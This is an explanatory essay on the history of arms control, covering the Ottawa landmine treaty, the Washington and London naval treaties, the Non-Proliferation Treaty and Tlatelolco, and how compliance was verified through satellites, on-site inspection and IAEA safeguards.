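The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, also works by consensus. Some governments wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but several large users would not agree. In May 1996 the members instead agreed on tighter limits. Armies could keep using the mines if, among other things, metal detectors could find them and those scattered outside marked areas deactivated themselves.

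Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. Fifty took part, and 24 more sent observers, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). At the end, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, unexpectedly invited them to come back within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Canada and its partners, including Austria, Norway and South Africa, worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private organisations. The partners wrote the ban they wanted and let others decide whether to join, without first trying to persuade every military power.

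The final negotiations on the mine ban treaty, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States joined late and asked for changes, including an exemption for mines in Korea, a delay of several years and easier withdrawal for states whose vital interests were at risk. Under the consensus rule used in Geneva, it could have held up the text until it got them. It could not find enough support in Oslo, so it dropped its proposals and did not sign.

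Canada and its partners therefore got a strict treaty quickly. They went from an invitation to a signed treaty in fourteen months, and it could enter into force without any particular state's ratification. It has no exceptions for particular countries or types of anti-personnel mine. Global Rift, drawing on the campaign's annual survey, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The test ban, by contrast, took nearly three years to negotiate and is still not in force after thirty years.

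China, Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan stayed out of the mine ban treaty. They might have refused a complete ban in any forum, so the choice of forum may not be why they stayed out. The stigma against mines influenced some non-members for a time, most clearly the United States, but it had little effect on Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production.

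Russia's absence also made its neighbours' commitment to the treaty fragile. Five countries that had given up a weapon Russia kept have since left the treaty, which now has 162 parties. A forum that required Russia's consent could have prevented this imbalance, but only by producing a weaker rule or none.

China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all accepted the 1996 limits on mines, which are weaker than the ban and still bind the five countries that left it. Russian forces have nevertheless used mines that violate those limits, so getting a military power to join did not guarantee that it would comply.

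A proposal can also lose legitimacy when its sponsors leave an established forum. The European Union went outside the UN to draft a code of conduct for space activities. According to Project Ploughshares, the code failed partly because many developing countries objected to being left out of the process. Canada and its partners avoided that problem in the landmine talks by admitting any government that accepted the aim of a ban, and many of the most heavily mined countries, such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, wanted one.

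## What each side gave and what it got

A government that can block a treaty or stay out of it will accept limits only if it gains enough in return. The naval powers that met in Washington in 1921 exchanged limits on the same kinds of ship. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries gave up a weapon that five others kept, so they wanted something else in exchange.

### Fewer battleships and no new bases

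In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships they could hardly afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November with an offer to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan made matching cuts. Five powers signed a treaty the following February. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these ceilings:

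| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of US total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years.

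Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength. They assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, just short of that margin, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent on condition that the United States and Britain did not strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Without strong bases nearby, an American fleet would struggle to use its full advantage in Japanese waters, so Japan gained naval dominance in its own region. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes agreed because he believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

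Each government then tried to keep its own islands out of the freeze. Hawaii, Australia and New Zealand were exempt. The freeze applied to British possessions only east of longitude 110° east, which left Britain free to build a large base at Singapore. Japan wanted the Bonin Islands and Amami-Oshima to count as part of Japan proper, but the treaty lists both among the places Japan could not fortify further.

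The Japanese also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans considered unfinished. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more ships and scrapped two older ones, while Britain gained the right to build two in exchange for scrapping four.

### What the cables gave away

Hughes had a good idea of how far Japan would go, because American codebreakers were reading its delegation's cables. Herbert Yardley ran the codebreaking office, later known as the Black Chamber, from New York. On 28 November it intercepted instructions from Tokyo that listed four positions, in order of preference:

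- 70 per cent of American strength
- 65 per cent
- 60 per cent, if Japan kept the *Mutsu* and obtained limits on Pacific fortifications
- 60 per cent on Hughes's original terms, which the delegation was to avoid if possible

The cables also revealed that Tokyo had encouraged newspapers to demand 70 per cent, to make it look as if the delegation had no room to compromise.

NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) concludes that the decoded messages helped American negotiators bring Japan to its minimum position. Markle's *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (1985) gives them less credit. Hughes had settled on 60 per cent before the conference and hardly moved from it, and the American ambassador in Tokyo was telling him independently that the Japanese government wanted an agreement. The decoded messages probably made it easier for Hughes to hold firm, but he did not get his original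 terms, since Japan kept the *Mutsu* and got the limits on bases it wanted.

Katō had a better reason to settle than American pressure. On 1 December he warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a building race would leave Japan with less than 60 per cent. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw a smaller American fleet as a smaller threat to Japanese interests. A race would also have cost Japan much more than the treaty, and Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who had just become prime minister, wanted to spend the savings on education and infrastructure.

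The naval deal also depended on political agreements made at the same conference. The United States, Britain, Japan and France agreed to consult one another in a Pacific crisis. Their pact replaced an alliance between Britain and Japan that Washington feared could draw Britain into a war on Japan's side. Nine powers signed a treaty on trade and sovereignty in China. Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, argues that none of these treaties could have emerged without the others and that Britain mediated between the United States and Japan. In the naval talks, for example, Katō told the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that a deal on bases would help him defend the lower ratio at home, and Balfour took the message to Hughes.

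### Cruisers, London and Japan's exit

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many a navy could build. Governments that could no longer compete in battleships competed in cruisers, and many built up to the size limit. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its sea routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones because it had fewer bases where they could refuel.

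According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the 1930 treaty dealt with this by dividing cruisers into heavy and light types. The United States could have more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. Japan received about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The United States also agreed to delay some of its heavy cruisers, so Japan would stay above 70 per cent of the American tonnage in that class for several years. The powers extended the pause in battleship building through 1936, except for France and Italy, which rejected the new cruiser limits.

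Many Japanese naval officers considered even these terms a humiliation. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had forced the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died the next year. The navy's leaders now wanted formal equality. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of another London conference when the other powers refused it an equal limit. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited the size of ships but not their total tonnage. Japan secretly built the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

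Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control usually reflects a state's willingness to adjust its forces rather than creating it. Japan's exit fits this argument, because its politics had turned against the terms even as they improved for Japan. The argument explains the 1922 treaty less well, because all three governments wanted to save money but none could safely stop building alone. The treaty let them stop together.

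### The nuclear exchange, article by article

The NPT divides its parties into two groups. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, including any country that builds a bomb later.

Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help other countries make them. They gave up little by agreeing to this, since none was eager to share its bombs. The main sacrifice is in Article II, in which the other parties promise not to make nuclear weapons or acquire them in any other way.

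Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, and West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In response, the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. Article III also forbids any party to export nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards, so countries outside the treaty have more trouble buying fuel and equipment.

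Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties to help others develop it if they can. Mexico had pressed for this provision. Article V promised access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals, but nobody has found a practical use for it.

In Article VI, all parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, no limit on the number of weapons and no penalty. A non-nuclear-weapon state therefore gave up the right to the bomb on the day it joined and opened its plants to inspectors soon afterwards, while the five nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate. The Soviet Union had rejected a similar sequence in 1946, when it did not yet have the bomb.

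### Why governments accepted unequal terms

The United States and the Soviet Union both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A new nuclear power might start a war that drew them in, or stop following its patron's lead. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. For years it refused any treaty that would have allowed an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and partly crewed by West Germans. The United States let the plan lapse, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had largely agreed on the wording of Articles I and II. The United States interprets that wording as still allowing it to keep bombs on its allies' territory under American control.

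A more direct reason for other governments to join was that their neighbours would give up the bomb too. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, uses archival records from Australia and Switzerland to argue that states hesitated to renounce nuclear weapons without assurance that others would comply, and became more willing to join when they saw signs that the system worked. If so, inspection was part of what they got as well as what they gave.

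For many of the countries best able to build a bomb, an important part of the exchange lay outside the treaty. The United States had promised to defend West Germany, Japan and its other allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so they gave up less by renouncing their own bombs. Even so, West Germany ratified the treaty only in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The United States pressed South Korea to ratify in 1975, while the South Korean government was secretly looking into building a bomb.

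Countries outside the alliances received much less. In June 1968 the Security Council welcomed promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek immediate help, through the council, for any non-nuclear party to the treaty threatened with nuclear attack. Each of the three could still veto that help. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and then watched it test a bomb in 1964, had sought firmer guarantees but didn't get them, and it never joined the treaty.

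Guarantees also depend on the country that gives them. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen other European states' security, according to Perry World House (2026).

### A treaty written by countries without the bomb

Latin American governments had already made a different exchange. The Cuban missile crisis had shown that other countries' weapons could make the region a target, and Mexico led talks on keeping such weapons out. Over 20 countries initially signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in Mexico City in 1967, and every country in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined (Anduiza 2026, *Latin America's Long Game*).

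The Treaty of Tlatelolco is stricter than the NPT because its members may not let anyone else station nuclear weapons on their territory. In return, they asked outside powers for two commitments. One protocol applies the ban to territories in the region that belong to outside countries, such as Puerto Rico and French Guiana. In the other, the five nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members, a promise the NPT does not contain. All five had ratified this second protocol by 1979, though several attached conditions.

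The drafters also kept holdouts from blocking the treaty, as holdouts later blocked the test ban. The treaty was to take full effect only when every eligible country and outside power had ratified it, but any member could waive that condition and be bound at once, and most did. Brazil ratified without the waiver and Argentina did not ratify, so the region's two most advanced nuclear programmes stayed outside for more than two decades. Both countries came fully under the treaty in 1994, after elected governments had replaced military rule and the two had agreed to inspect each other.

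Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* studied 109 countries eligible to join regional bans on nuclear weapons. Those that expected conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, which suggests that the promise not to attack had some value. Countries were less likely to ratify if they were involved in military disputes or had nuclear resources of their own, so the bans appeal least to the governments with the strongest reasons and best means to build a bomb.

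### The extension of 1995 and the failure of 2026

The NPT's original term gave countries without the bomb some leverage. Under Article X, the parties had to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A series of fixed periods would have let countries without the bomb demand progress on disarmament before each renewal.

In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996, pursue a ban on producing bomb material and continue reducing their arsenals. To win over Arab governments, the conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The countries without the bomb had permanently given up their best bargaining tool, the power to refuse an extension, for promises that others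 could delay. The test ban has still not taken effect, the talks on bomb material stalled, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

The nuclear powers have cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now. But the United States and Russia made most of those cuts for their own reasons as the Cold War ended, and their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Scheinman (2021) describes parties divided into rigid camps, some of which see slow disarmament as bad faith while others blame it on relations between the major powers.

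The parties review the treaty about every five years, and the last three conferences failed to agree on a final document. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. The 2026 conference met in New York from late April to 22 May, a few weeks after the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran.

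*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence permanently ruling out an Iranian nuclear weapon. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text to a decision because he saw no consensus. When he sought agreement only on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

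The quarrel over Iran drew attention away from an older one over disarmament. Despite their own disputes, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the provisions that were cut or weakened, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The conference president might not have secured agreement even without the dispute over Iran.

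The failure weakened the main forum in which countries without nuclear weapons can press those with them to keep their side of the exchange. It did not change anyone's legal obligations, and the treaty still has 191 parties.

### Did the treaty keep countries from building the bomb?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, well short of the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared. Four of them are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

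This record doesn't prove that the treaty worked. Countries choose whether to join, and one that never wanted a bomb could join without giving anything up and still receive the benefits. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and then joined in 1991. In a simple comparison, its later restraint would count as evidence for the treaty, although South Africa decided to disarm before it joined.

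Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty from its measurable characteristics. They then paired members with similar non-members, so that membership was as nearly as possible the only difference between them. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

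CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes this as the strongest statistical evidence so far, but explains why it can't settle the question. Researchers can match countries only on things they can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has reason to hide that. Two countries may match on every measure even though only one secretly wants a bomb, and that country may be the one that stays out of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be very large to reverse their result.

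Other research is less consistent. In one review of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear link. Nuclear programmes are rare and secret, so classifying a few cases differently can change a study's result. Jones models how countries enter and leave nuclear programmes, and finds that the wider non-proliferation system discourages countries without a programme from starting one.

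The treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, though perhaps by less than the sixfold difference suggests. South Korea's case supports this view, because it joined under pressure while its government was still interested in a bomb. It also shows that the treaty worked alongside American threats and guarantees, and no statistical model can fully separate their effects.

### Does arms control work only between equals?

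Some people argue that only equals can agree to limit their weapons. A country that is ahead has no reason to give up its lead, and a country that is behind will not sign an agreement that makes its inferiority permanent. Two equal powers can accept the same limit without changing the balance between them. If this is right, it is discouraging for agreements to limit AI, because the United States is ahead of China.

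There is good evidence that states accept limits more readily when they are near parity. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. In 1932, Germany refused to accept permanent military inferiority. Zaidi and Dafoe include parity among the conditions that might have saved the Baruch Plan.

The Washington treaty partly supports the claim. Britain and the United States accepted equal limits, but Japan accepted 60 per cent of that limit, and France and Italy a third each. American superiority also helped produce the agreement. Costlow stresses that a country's capacity to build weapons matters as well as the weapons it already has. The United States could outbuild everyone if Congress paid for it, so Britain and Japan had good reason to settle before that happened.

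A defender of the parity argument can reply that the treaty collapsed because Japan came to reject its lower ratio. This is a serious point about how long unequal limits last, but these lasted about fourteen years, and the 1930 agreement had moved Japan closer to equality before Japan left. Japan's position in 1922 was also less unequal than the tonnage ratio, because the limits on bases gave it the advantage in the waters it most wanted to defend.

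The NPT is a harder case for the parity argument because it is the most unequal of the major arms control treaties and also one of the most widely accepted. Even its two main drafters were unequal. In 1968, the United States had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

Parity still helps to explain who stayed out of the NPT. Most countries that gave up the bomb were not military rivals of the nuclear powers, or were protected by one. India faced a nuclear-armed China without such protection, and Pakistan would not give up the bomb unless India did. Argentina and Brazil, which were closely matched, gave up the option together. Parity seems to matter most between rivals who would have to rely on the restricted weapon against each other, and even then a weaker country may accept unequal terms if it gets something else it needs.

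Equality can also make agreement harder when there are more than two rivals. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control will suit three nuclear peers, and reports that American concern about China's growing arsenal helped to prevent an extension of New START. A government that fears having to fight both rivals at once may want as many weapons as the two combined, but three countries cannot all have that. Britain once aimed to match the next two largest navies combined, and had to abandon that standard before it could accept equality with the United States in 1922.

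## How compliance was checked

A government that agrees to limit its weapons needs to know that its rival is doing the same. In principle, it can always find out if the rival lets inspectors go wherever they like, and inspectors cost almost nothing compared with an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments so seldom agree to limit arms under such inspections.

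During the test ban talks, Khrushchev feared that inspectors would learn more than they came to find out. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it shows the other side where to attack.

### A minimum and a maximum

Coe and Vaynman express this as a bargaining model in which country B might secretly arm and country A monitors it. Let *p* be the chance that monitoring catches a violation. An agreement that relies on inspectors has to meet two requirements:

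- Transparency: *p* must be high enough that cheating does not pay for B.
- Security: *p* must be low enough that A gains more from keeping the agreement than from exploiting what its inspectors have learned.

The first requirement sets a minimum for *p* and the second sets a maximum. Agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Suppose the model has a single round, in which B gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if A catches it (the numbers are invented). If A catches cheating with probability *p*, B's expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 30 − 50*p*, which falls to zero when *p* reaches 0.6. Monitoring must therefore catch at least 60 per cent of violations to remove B's incentive to cheat.

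Suppose the agreement saves A 40 in military spending, while the secrets its inspectors pick up would be worth 50*p* in a war or an arms race. A does better to keep the agreement as long as 50*p* is no more than 40, so *p* can be as high as 0.8. Any level of monitoring between 60 and 80 per cent will satisfy both countries.

If B does the restricted work inside its most sensitive military bases, the secrets might be worth 100*p*. A would then be tempted to exploit them once *p* passed 0.4. B knows this and will refuse the 60 per cent that A needs, so the two governments can't reach an agreement even if both want one.

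The minimum rises when a country can arm quickly, when it would gain a lot by cheating successfully, or when the weapon resembles something civilian. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to police than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a country already facing a hundred. The maximum depends on what else is kept near the restricted weapon. In the model, agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that A responds to any violation it detects, which real governments do not always do.

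A may also be able to reach the minimum with its own spies and satellites. B then does not need to admit anyone, and the second requirement does not apply.

### Battleships, armies and palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch. The British Admiralty told the cabinet in 1932 that checking the number of ships was "clearly unnecessary", but conceded that a navy might hide a small excess in a ship's tonnage.

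Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain did not want them. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on a British promise of help against Germany, and inspectors would have shown how little that promise was worth. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were. These fears help explain why the World Disarmament Conference failed, but France and Germany disagreed so deeply over equality that it might well have failed anyway.

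The second case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to inspect it. But the United States was backing attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

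The third case is the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Most later agreements covered only what each side could monitor by itself.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not that fear of inspectors caused all of the spending. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) raises the earlier question of why adversaries negotiate at all.

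### SALT I and the warheads it missed

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, negotiators had worked hard to find limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. Each government would use its national technical means, mainly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them.

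The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to defending two sites against missiles, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Both governments feared that a good defence on one side would make the other build more missiles to overwhelm it. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

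The other agreement, known as the Interim Agreement or SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines reliably but could not count the missiles themselves, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix.

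A silo looks the same from orbit whether its missile carries one warhead or several. The United States had begun fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile hit several targets. SALT I allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, so it permitted this. By 1975 the United States had put missiles with three warheads in 550 of its silos and single-warhead missiles in the other 504. That made 2,154 warheads on the same 1,054 launchers. Its new submarine missile usually carried about ten warheads.

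The limits of satellites were only part of the reason the two countries did not ban MIRVs. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union predictably refused. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have let it catch up. The United States was ahead in MIRVs and did not want to give them up for little in return.

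In 1974 the two governments agreed in outline that each could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to a summary published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). They still needed a way to tell which missiles had MIRVs, and a draft from November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, lists the problem as unresolved. Each side could observe the other's flight tests, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 counted every missile of a given type as having MIRVs once a country had tested that type with them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries broadly kept to its limits for several years.

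Satellite evidence could also be ambiguous. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the building of new silos after the freeze among alleged Soviet violations. The Soviet Union said the structures were launch-control posts. The two sides took the dispute to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum they had set up for such cases, and the United States eventually dropped the matter.

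The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the growing separation between missiles and space rockets. Another possible explanation is that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States in 1964 and had caught up by 1972. All three explanations fit both cases, so we cannot use this comparison to choose between them.

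### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, which could move at night and hide, so the two sides could not rely on satellites as they had in 1972.

In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then began to think about what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth aircraft and advanced radar. Critics in Washington called the American proposal "Fruit Loops", because Soviet inspectors could have asked to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all.

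The hardest problem was a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage and left the plant in closed canisters. Opening every canister would have shown the Americans far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept.

American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate. It measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, and revealed little else. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates at Votkinsk, while up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a former missile plant at Magna, Utah. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

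Other inspectors checked each side's initial declaration of its missiles, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty became possible because both sides came to see inspection as less dangerous. The scanner is good evidence for this, since it reduced what inspectors could learn without making a violation much easier to hide. But the Soviet change of mind also had political causes. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. Civilian leaders overruled him, partly because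 they thought the army was hiding its own incompetence. Stalin's or Khrushchev's government might have judged the risk too great on the same facts. The model is therefore hard to use for prediction, because an outsider may not learn how dangerous a government thinks inspections are until it accepts or refuses them.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 1 June 2001, as the treaty provided, though its missile ban continued. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it no longer had the right to send inspectors. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

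### Auditing nuclear material

Unlike inspectors who count missiles, the IAEA has to check that civilian plants, which may lawfully hold tons of nuclear material, do not lose enough of it to make a bomb. Each plant keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors compare these accounts with what they count, weigh and sample. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens between visits.

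The agency needs to decide how large a loss of material matters and how soon it must detect one. It measures a loss against the **significant quantity**, the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* notes that the figure allows for material lost during manufacture and differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

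The detection time is the longest period that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. It should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. As the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains, the agency assumes that the country already has the necessary plants and has made and tested the rest of the bomb. The IAEA has these standard goals:

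| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

At a power reactor with a pool of spent fuel, each fuel assembly, a bundle of rods several metres long, contains four or five kilograms of plutonium, so two assemblies hold a significant quantity. If inspectors visit every three months and someone removes two assemblies the day after a visit, the inspectors should discover the loss within about 90 days. Extracting and shaping the plutonium would take one to three months, so they might be just in time. Their work is fairly simple, because they can count the assemblies and check the camera footage for any sign of a heavy transport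 cask.

Plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder are much harder to audit. A plant that starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 790 should have 210 left. If inspectors measure 207, the missing three kilograms are well below a significant quantity and may be stuck in the pipes. But if measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent of what the plant receives, the margin of error is eight kilograms, which is one significant quantity. At a plant ten times larger, the margin would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency uses cameras and frequent or continuous inspection at such plants because the accounts alone cannot rule out a theft.

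The goal of detecting the theft of separated plutonium within a month is also loose. A country could convert plutonium metal for use in a bomb in seven to ten days and plutonium oxide in one to three weeks, so inspectors might discover the theft after the bomb was finished.

### What Iraq hid, and the protocol of 1997

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in buildings at the same centre that the inspectors did not enter. Iraq also built a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which it never declared.

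In the summer of 1991, inspectors sent under the Security Council's ceasefire terms discovered that Iraq had been using giant magnets to separate uranium isotopes, a method that most experts had thought obsolete. Iraq had broken its obligation to declare all its nuclear material, but routine inspections had little chance of catching it because they compared the records of declared plants with their stock and so would not find an undeclared plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion and had hardly ever used the power.

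Iraq also planned to misuse its declared reactor fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel and make one bomb before inspectors, who visited about every six months, noticed. In November 1990 the inspectors correctly reported that none of the fuel was missing, while the government was preparing to take it. The bombing of Iraq stopped the project in January 1991.

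In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model **Additional Protocol**, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. It made three main changes:

- States declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can visit these places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to visit undeclared places to resolve a question.
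- Inspectors can take swabs and other environmental samples there. Enrichment leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away.

The Additional Protocol let the agency assess whether a country's activities made sense as a whole. A country that makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant, for example, has to explain why. Where the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can relax its detection goals for declared material.

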